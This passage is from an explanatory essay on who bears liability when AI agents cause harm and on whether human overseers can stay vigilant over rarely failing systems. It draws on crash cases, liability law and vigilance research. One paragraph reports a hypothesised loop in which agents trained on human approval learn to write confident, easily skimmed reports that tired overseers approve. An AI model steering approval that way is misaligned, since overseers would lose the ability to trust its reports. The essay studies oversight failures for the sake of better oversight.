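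It could also check whether the process worked by asking whether the audits found anything, whether anyone changed a limit as a result, and whether the system blocked forbidden actions when someone tried them. IMDA recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A firm can test its clerk in a similar way by slipping false invoices into the queue, with a safeguard to stop any real payment. The share the clerk catches, such as 18 out of 20, indicates how well the clerk spots false invoices, which the clerk's approval rate does not.

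Hindsight is a risk here, because every process looks like a failure after an accident. The Alaska court worried about this when it refused to make Brian Hall's parents pay for not searching his room. A fairer test is how well the process worked before the accident, judged by evidence that the firm had or could easily have collected at the time. If a firm's clerk caught 18 of 20 planted invoices in May and a real one gets through in June, the firm has a reasonable defence, while one that never tested its clerk has a much weaker one.

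But if the firm took all seven steps and the agent still sent $200,000 to a stranger, the supplier's negligence claim would probably fail. The moral duty to answer for an agent, which Baum and colleagues defend, would entitle the supplier to an explanation but not to the $200,000. To compensate the supplier of a careful firm, the law would need a rule that applies even when no one was careless.

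## The case for moving liability away from the individual overseer

Employers and manufacturers are already subject to rules of that kind. People who want to extend those rules to AI agents care about the unpaid supplier, but also about the overseer. When an automated system fails, the person who was supposed to be watching it often gets the blame, even if they could have done little to prevent the failure. Extending the rules would make the deployer or the developer pay instead.

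### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares overseers who take the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology rather than the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

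Certification can have a similar effect. Under the American rules Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. Approval prompts could work the same way. If an agent asks permission before it sends $200,000 to a stranger, it has done what its maker promised, and only the clerk who clicked "approve" is left to blame.

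Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story came out. Elish is also writing about public blame rather than legal liability, so the danger Elish describes doesn't determine who should pay.

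### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Software was driving the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each switch, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though the company's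 cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the human take over. Even then, it didn't brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the crash entirely. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Tests after the crash suggested that the Volvo's system would have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

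Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming video for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said the video was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the death.

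Uber had itself weakened this last safeguard. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from the driver-facing cameras. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency doesn't assign blame, and American law bars using its reports in civil claims for damages.

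Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.

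Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had real control over the car and broke Uber's ban on using phones. But Uber had built a system that relied on one person's attention for hours. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it made three changes that Vasquez could not have made herself: it put a second employee back in the car, installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds, and reactivated the Volvo's braking.

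The family's compensation, however, came from Uber. This is normal under vicarious liability, and an employer usually has more money. If the wholesale firm's clerk carelessly approves a bad payment, the supplier will sue the firm. A rule that moved civil liability to companies would therefore change less for the clerk than it seems. It would matter most when the clerk had been careful, or when the overseer had no employer. It also wouldn't have prevented Vasquez's criminal prosecution.

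### A jury divides the fault

A year after Herzberg's death, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

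McGee, like Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road, and he conceded that he hadn't been driving safely. The judge held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention, and the jury seems to have agreed, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

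The judgment requires Tesla to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Jurors still thought McGee was twice as responsible as Tesla, but they also considered how Tesla had designed his role, which no criminal court did in Vasquez's case.

Dividing fault this way protects bystanders better than it protects overseers. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. If McGee himself had been injured and sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most states because of his 67% share of the fault.

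The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and four business groups support it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also think companies will leave out new safety technology if adding one feature exposes them to claims for not adding others.

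Their point about other cars is stronger for automatic braking than for the limits on Autopilot, because General Motors was already selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. These features weren't yet common, but Judge Hand ruled against the tugs' owner at a time when radios weren't common on tugboats either.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The reduction would still leave Tesla owing about $128 million in punitive damages.

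### Treating the deployer as an employer

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) proposes that people should be vicariously liable for their AI systems, as employers are for their employees. In Lior's view, every AI system is "judgment-proof", meaning it has nothing a court could take, so liability can influence only the "principal", the person or company the system acts for. The principal can also take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, whereas the victim usually can't do anything.

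Negligence law mostly doesn't address how much a firm uses an AI agent. If the agent misdirects one payment in 5,000 and the average bill is $200,000, a firm that makes 1,000 payments a month can expect to misdirect about $40,000 a month, and a firm that makes 10,000 can expect to misdirect about $400,000. If both firms take every reasonable precaution, neither is negligent, and their suppliers bear the losses. Under Lior's rule the firms would bear them, so each would have a reason to consider whether the agent was still worth using for bills that large.

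Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and software can't be careless in the way a person can. A court could ask instead whether a competent bookkeeper who made the same payment would have been careless, much as the snowmobile case held a child to an adult's standard.

A harder problem is that the rule doesn't always move liability away from the overseer. At the wholesale firm it would protect the clerk, because the agent acts for the firm. But a subscriber whose Dot does the shopping is both principal and overseer. If the Dot harmed a stranger in a way nobody could have foreseen, the subscriber would have to pay even after supervising it carefully. An employer-style rule therefore makes more sense for businesses than for households, unless households have insurance.

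### Making the developer pay

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the developer is usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. This argument gets stronger as agents improve, because while a clerk can catch a payment with an extra zero, the rare errors that remain may come from something in the agent's training that no clerk could see.

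American product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, it has a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If every car has the same poorly designed brake, the cars have a design defect, and courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent. Courts generally treat AI mistakes that result from training as design defects, so the victim has to show how the developer could have trained the model better, and few victims can. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data more like a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be liable without proof of carelessness.

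The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that its own later updates introduce.

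Under the directive, an overseer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a European court had found Autopilot defective on facts like those in Key Largo, Angulo could have claimed his whole loss from Tesla, and Tesla could then have sought McGee's share from him. In Florida, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the loss, plus the punitive damages.

But the directive wouldn't help the wholesale firm's supplier. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not including things they use exclusively for work. A Dot that books the wrong flights causes a purely financial loss, so its user couldn't claim either. Many of the mistakes agents are likely to make in offices and online shops cause only financial losses, and victims would have to rely on contracts or other national rules.

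The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, takes a more direct approach. It would make developers strictly liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026). Under such a rule, the supplier could receive compensation even if the firm had taken all seven steps described earlier. The rule would be harder to justify if a deployer had removed the developer's safeguards.

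### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide who must pay for the harm.

AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI agent, but it doesn't create any new liability. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the wholesale firm's agent loses money in a new way, for example, the firm can still argue that no sensible firm would have expected it. The law applies to users as well as developers, so it doesn't favour the overseer, and the people in a case have to argue about one another's decisions.

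### Dividing responsibility by layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers a scheme for that argument. It traces an AI system's behaviour to choices people made at each of five layers. The table applies the scheme to an invoice agent.

| Layer | Who makes the choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and the developer | Rewarding the model for finishing tasks |
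| Training | The developer | Using training data with few forged invoices |
| Deployment | The deployer or a software provider | Allowing payments of $200,000 |
| Use | The user | Telling the agent to clear a backlog by Friday |
| Continuing care | The user or operator | Auditing payments and acting on warning signs |

At each layer, a court would then ask whether the choice was the party's own and how specific its intention was. It would also ask whether the choice caused the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and what share of the liability the party should bear.

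Hilbert compares a model to a die. Its maker decides how many sides it has and how they are weighted, but not which number comes up. The maker can therefore be responsible for the risk of a bad roll without having chosen that roll. If a rare run of numbers would cause damage and the maker clearly warned of this, more of the responsibility might pass to the person who kept rolling.

In Tempe, Uber made nearly all the choices at the first three layers, and it had duties at the last because it was supposed to supervise its drivers. Vasquez was responsible only for part of the continuing care. The scheme shows Uber's role much more clearly than a criminal charge against one driver did, but the number of layers a party controlled doesn't determine its share of responsibility. Tesla also set its software's objectives, trained it and decided where people could use it, but the jury still put two-thirds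 of the responsibility on McGee. Hilbert accepts that courts would need a rule for dividing responsibility, because nobody can calculate the shares precisely.

The scheme does suggest how shares of responsibility should change as agents improve. In Hilbert's view, a party bears more responsibility the more specifically it intended what happened. People give weak agents detailed instructions and strong agents broad goals, such as "make me $1 million". A user's share would therefore tend to fall as agents improve, while the choices of whoever built the agent and gave it access would matter more. Even with a vague goal, the user would still be responsible for risks they should have known about.

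Hilbert claims that American courts are already converging on this reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Three of the four main cases he cites were early rulings that let a claim go ahead without finding anyone liable. Hilbert has also given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media.

His proposals for cases where nobody can work out each party's share of the responsibility are more practical. American law on toxic waste makes each contributor liable for the full cost unless it can show that its share is smaller. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people for injuries, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements, without a finding that a vaccine was to blame. A similar fund for agents could pay the supplier without a trial over whether the clerk, the firm or the developer had been careless.

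### Could the agent bear a share itself?

Some legal thinkers would treat AI systems like children, who take on more of the liability as they grow up while their parents' duties shrink. On this view, a more autonomous system would have more legal personality, meaning it could hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Yet the same resolution suggested that a trainer's responsibility should grow with a robot's autonomy. By 2020, Parliament had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

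A German child with an inheritance can pay for a broken window, but the comparison with children fails because an agent would own only what somebody had given it. Suppose the wholesale firm sets up its agent as a legal person with $50,000, and the agent sends $200,000 to a stranger. The supplier could recover at most $50,000 from the agent. If the agent's liability replaced the firm's, the firm would have capped its own losses at a quarter of the damage.

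Giving AI agents legal personality would also require deciding what counts as one legal person. If 2,000 firms used the same invoice agent, they might be using one legal person or 2,000. If the developer replaced the underlying model, a court would have to decide whether the new version was liable for the old one's debts.

In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), the legal scholar Nadia Banteka argues that the more autonomous, aware or intentional a system is, the more restricted its legal personality should be. This makes sense if the concern is that people will use the system to avoid liability, because owners can most plausibly deny responsibility for a highly autonomous agent. It seems backwards if legal personality is a reward for ability, as adulthood is for a teenager.

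Daniel Gervais and John Nay would hold people, rather than the agent itself, responsible for an agent's conduct. A court could still judge what the agent did. It might decide that a competent bookkeeper wouldn't have made the payment, and then charge the loss to the firm or the developer. As with older children, the agent's own behaviour would be held to a standard, but the defendant wouldn't be an agent with no money.

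The best argument for making AI a legal person is that a victim would have one defendant to sue when several companies blame each other. Joint liability achieves this without a new kind of legal person, because the victim can claim full damages from one company, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

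Future agents might make the question more serious. Herbosch thinks the law may eventually have to pay more attention to an agent's own behaviour and less to the humans around it. Hilbert thinks people would stop being responsible only if a system could replace all the goals they had given it, which he says no existing system can do.

### Would overseers stop taking care?

If someone else always pays for mistakes, both overseers and companies have less reason to check. A firm that knew the developer would cover every wrong payment might stop phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details, even though the call takes little effort and the developer can't make it.

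Herbosch shares this worry and gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate but relies solely on its analysis to treat a patient. Holding only the developer liable would free the doctor from liability and might keep a useful tool off the market. Herbosch would make users more accountable the better they can judge the risks of using a system. By that test, the wholesale firm should bear more liability than its clerk, who didn't choose the agent, and a hospital should bear more than someone who relies on a Dot.

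Supporters of moving liability can reply that the party that pays the victim need not be the one that finally bears the loss. Suppose the supplier recovers $200,000 from the wholesale firm. The firm then brings a recourse claim against the developer, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible because of a known fault and the firm 40% responsible because it had removed its approval limit. The firm gets back $120,000 and bears $80,000. The supplier doesn't have to wait for the court to divide the loss, and both companies have a reason to be more careful.

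A version of this can work for employees too. German labour courts generally don't make employees compensate their employer for slight carelessness. Employees bear part of the loss if their carelessness was ordinary and usually all of it if it was gross, though courts can reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to their pay. A clerk who missed a skilful forgery would owe nothing, while one who approved payments all afternoon without opening an invoice might owe a lot. Britain's rules for self-driving cars also leave the driver with a limited duty, since a driver who ignores a demand to take over can lose the immunity.

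Software companies' contracts often limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees. If the wholesale firm pays $30,000 a year for its agent, such a clause could reduce its $120,000 claim to $30,000. The developer would then have little financial reason to fix the fault, and a small deployer would bear losses it couldn't have prevented. To hold developers liable, lawmakers would have to restrict these clauses as well as give victims a claim.

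The objection also assumes that overseers are careful mainly because they might have to pay. Vasquez could have lost her job or gone to prison, yet she still took her eyes off the road. One case proves little, but Uber's cameras and second employee addressed her inattention more directly than a larger penalty would have.

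## Whether people can stay alert over systems that rarely fail

Rafaela Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone, but a driver without a phone might also have reacted slowly that night. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. Their performance dropped noticeably after the first half-hour. An overseer watching an AI agent for mistakes has a similar job, and has to wait longer for each mistake as the agent improves.

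### An impossible job

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used Mackworth's work to argue that automating a factory or a cockpit can leave its operators with an impossible job, because even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Employers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a clerk can click "approve" without reading the invoice.

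A further problem is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should believe the operator over the computer when they disagree.

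Operators may also have to take over when the computer fails, and by then the process is probably behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do that, and their skills have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never acquire.

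Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. But training isn't enough if a system can fail within seconds. Bainbridge thought such a system needed a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build it if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

The paper is only five pages long and consists mostly of reasoning from earlier studies. Experiments on how people monitor automation came later.

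### Experiments with simulated aircraft

The best known of these studies is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated plane on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people, the system's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

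After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose system's reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the system did it very well, however reliable it was. An accounts clerk who oversees an agent between phone calls is more like the people who had to fly the plane while monitoring the system.

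This experiment compared steady machines with erratic ones, so it is weaker evidence about what happens as a machine improves. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested that more directly. In two studies, people again flew by hand while monitoring several displays. The more reliable the automation was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also monitored worse as they gained experience and when the displays took more thought to interpret. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, had reported similar results and found that people who trusted automation more, or used it more often, were poorer monitors overall. In an experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh also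 found that constantly high reliability made people more complacent.

A good agent may fail only rarely. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested whether people would notice when an automatic system failed once in a 30-minute session. Among people who were also steering and managing fuel, only about half noticed a failure that came early in the session, and fewer noticed one that came late.

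In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the "degree of automation", or how much of a job the machine does, from collecting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved performance and reduced people's workload while the machine worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more automation coped worse and understood less of what was going on. These problems were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do, as AI agents do more or less by definition.

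### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Most people who oversee agents will review individual items, such as payments in a queue, rather than watch gauges. Their work is closer to that of an airport screener looking for guns, a kind of search that psychologists have studied separately from gauge monitoring.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target in a series of images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated this effect many times.

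Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal workload of an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the single set, where half the cases were positive, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

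Very rare targets are even harder to detect. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-security game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

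The wholesale firm's upgraded agent gets only 0.02% of payments wrong. If the clerk caught 27% of those errors, the firm would spend about $18,500 on checks for each one caught, compared with $5,000 if the clerk caught them all. Checking invoices differs from screening luggage, so the higher figure is only an illustration. But assuming the clerk catches every error understates the cost of catching each one.

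Some of these misses are easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that they catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last answer. A firm that holds each payment for 24 hours gives its clerk the same chance to correct a mistake. But Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that in harder searches, such as X-rays of packed bags, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers.

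### Why overseers miss mistakes

These experiments show that people miss things, but an employer who wants to help also needs to know why. People can miss things for at least five reasons, and extra effort or training helps with only some of them.

People who watch for rare events seem to run out of attention rather than get bored and stop trying. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress in two groups. One group had to respond to rare signals. The other had to respond to everything except the rare signals, which should have let them slip into a routine. Both groups got worse over time, and both found the work demanding and stressful. If attention does run out, telling people to concentrate won't help for long, and an employer would do better to offer breaks and shorter shifts.

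**People spend their effort elsewhere.** A clerk who has opened 3,000 correct invoices has good reason to spend less time on the next one and more on a supplier who is waiting for an answer. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers shouldn't call someone complacent just for missing a failure. Even an ideal monitor checks a reliable machine only occasionally and misses some failures while looking at something else. By their standard, a person is complacent only if they check less often than the ideal monitor would.

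People have more control over how they divide their effort than over how long their attention lasts, and experience can change how they divide it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used an automated adviser that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Participants who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. Similarly, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with plenty of targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets later.

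**Overseers lose track of what is happening.** An overseer can be alert and still not know what an agent has been doing. If a coding agent changes 40 files and then asks for help, the overseer first has to work out what it changed and why, just as a plant operator needed half an hour to get a feel for the process. Trying harder can't replace that time, but an agent can provide it by stopping in a safe state and leaving a readable record.

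**People defer to the machine.** Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, they do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. When an automatic aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

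Expertise gives some protection against being misled by an AI system's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. When the supposed AI was right, the least and the most experienced radiologists both got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

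Training seems to help less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It found both problems in experts and novices. The 2008 experiment had more encouraging results on complacency, but its extra training may not have been enough to stop people from following bad advice. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be "aware" of automation bias, but awareness alone probably does little to protect them from it.

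**People forget how to do the job.** In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

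The study wasn't an experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. It would also be surprising if the doctors lost that much skill within three months, so some of the decline may come from a habit of waiting for the AI to point something out. Either way, the doctors seem to have become worse at the work needed to catch the AI's mistakes.

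Skill loss is the problem that practice can most plausibly fix. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that idea was "laughable", giving them time on a simulator. The wholesale firm could have its clerk process one batch of invoices a week without the agent, and should count the clerk's time as a cost of using the agent.

### People who supervise AI agents

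Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) update this research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Mitchell and Ghosh had already argued against fully autonomous agents, and Passi co-wrote the primer that described the fruit-fly laboratory. They now make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Much of Mitchell and colleagues' argument concerns how many jobs the overseer has at once. Someone using an agent is trying to do their own work while approving its actions, following its plan, checking its tools and thinking about what could go wrong. After enough approval prompts, people stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who relied on an agent's plan to know what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they are sensible most of the time.

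Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) found a similar problem among ordinary users. In their experiment, 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could get involved at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where they were needed. But people readily trusted plans that were wrong but sounded plausible.

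Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that tired overseers could make agents worse. Developers often train models on signs of human approval, and tired people tend to approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim. Training could therefore reward agents for writing such reports, which would make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

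Their remedies match the causes fairly well:

- Overseers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs.
- The agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, which gives the overseer more context than a string of separate prompts.
- Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work unaided.
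- Someone could plant known errors in the agent's work, and a missed one could trigger a break or more training.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations and planted errors don't depend on overseers noticing that their own judgement has slipped. They also admit that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and that measuring how carefully people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

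Planting errors has a longer history than this list suggests, and Bainbridge was wary of it because operators will stop trusting a computer that is artificially made to fail more often. Airport security avoids this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling screeners straight afterwards that the images were tests. The wholesale firm could do the same by planting one false invoice among every 20 that the clerk reviews. The clerk would then be looking for something that turns up 5% of the time instead of 0.02%, and would learn about each miss within seconds.

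Some people will object that users adapt to every new tool, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Their evidence of lasting harm is also thin. They mention a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People might be expected to show less brain activity when a machine does some of the work, and this is little evidence of whether they could still check an agent's work next year. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it measured performance at the job itself.

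### How well the laboratory results transfer

Few of these experiments involved AI agents, and most lasted an hour or two. The participants were often students, and nobody was hurt or fired when a participant missed something. Real overseers have more at stake, which might keep them more alert, but they also work eight-hour shifts and have other tasks.

Agents also leave records. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in traditional vigilance experiments appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as needed. An overseer who watches an agent live is closer to Mackworth's volunteers, while a clerk reviewing a queue of held payments is closer to the radiologist, so the studies of rare targets are a better guide to the clerk's job. In those studies, experts missed 30% of cancers even though they could take their time.

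Some studies have not found these effects. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people monitor a simulated air traffic display for two hours, using an automatic aid that occasionally failed, and found no clear sign of complacency. The participants had nothing else to do, which fits the later finding that people monitor well when monitoring is their only task.

A more serious challenge came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. They reported that more automation didn't make the operators worse at handling failures or less aware of what was happening, contrary to the 2014 meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested their theory. Trained teams with well-designed control rooms might still avoid much of the problem, but most people who oversee AI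 agents have neither the training nor the equipment.

The experiment that would settle the question for agents is also hard to run. The wholesale firm's clerk would see two or three errors a year, so researchers would have to follow 100 such clerks for a year to observe about 240 errors. Laboratory studies use machines that fail much more often, and Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that people monitor machines less well as the machines become more reliable. If so, the laboratory figures may overstate how well people would oversee very reliable agents.

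The exact rate at which people catch errors in any particular job remains uncertain, but the evidence is good enough to reject a plan that depends on one busy person catching every rare error.

### Which lapses are faults

A court would find it hard to call a clerk careless for missing a forged invoice that most sensible people would have missed in the same conditions. Accident investigators use a similar idea, the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether someone equally qualified might well have made the same mistake in the same position.

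Planted errors could provide evidence of whether a reviewer or the working conditions caused a miss. Suppose a clerk misses a forgery at the end of a six-hour shift. If colleagues on similar shifts catch 18 of 20 comparable planted forgeries, the clerk may have been careless, but if they catch only six, the shift is the more likely problem.

However, the test has to be what other people *could* have done, not what they usually do. If every clerk in the office approves payments without opening them, the habit is still unreasonable, as with the tugs that had no radios, because any of the clerks could have chosen differently.

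Courts already make a related distinction about drivers who fall asleep. It makes little sense to blame a sleeping driver for not steering, but a driver who felt drowsy and kept going can be negligent for that earlier decision. Drowsiness usually gives some warning, while fading attention gives much less. An overseer who does notice their attention fading, or who knows the workload has become impossible, should take a break or tell the employer, if the job allows either.

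Courts haven't settled how these principles apply to AI agents, but the research suggests roughly the following division.

| What happened | Was the clerk at fault? | Was the firm at fault? |
|---|---|---|
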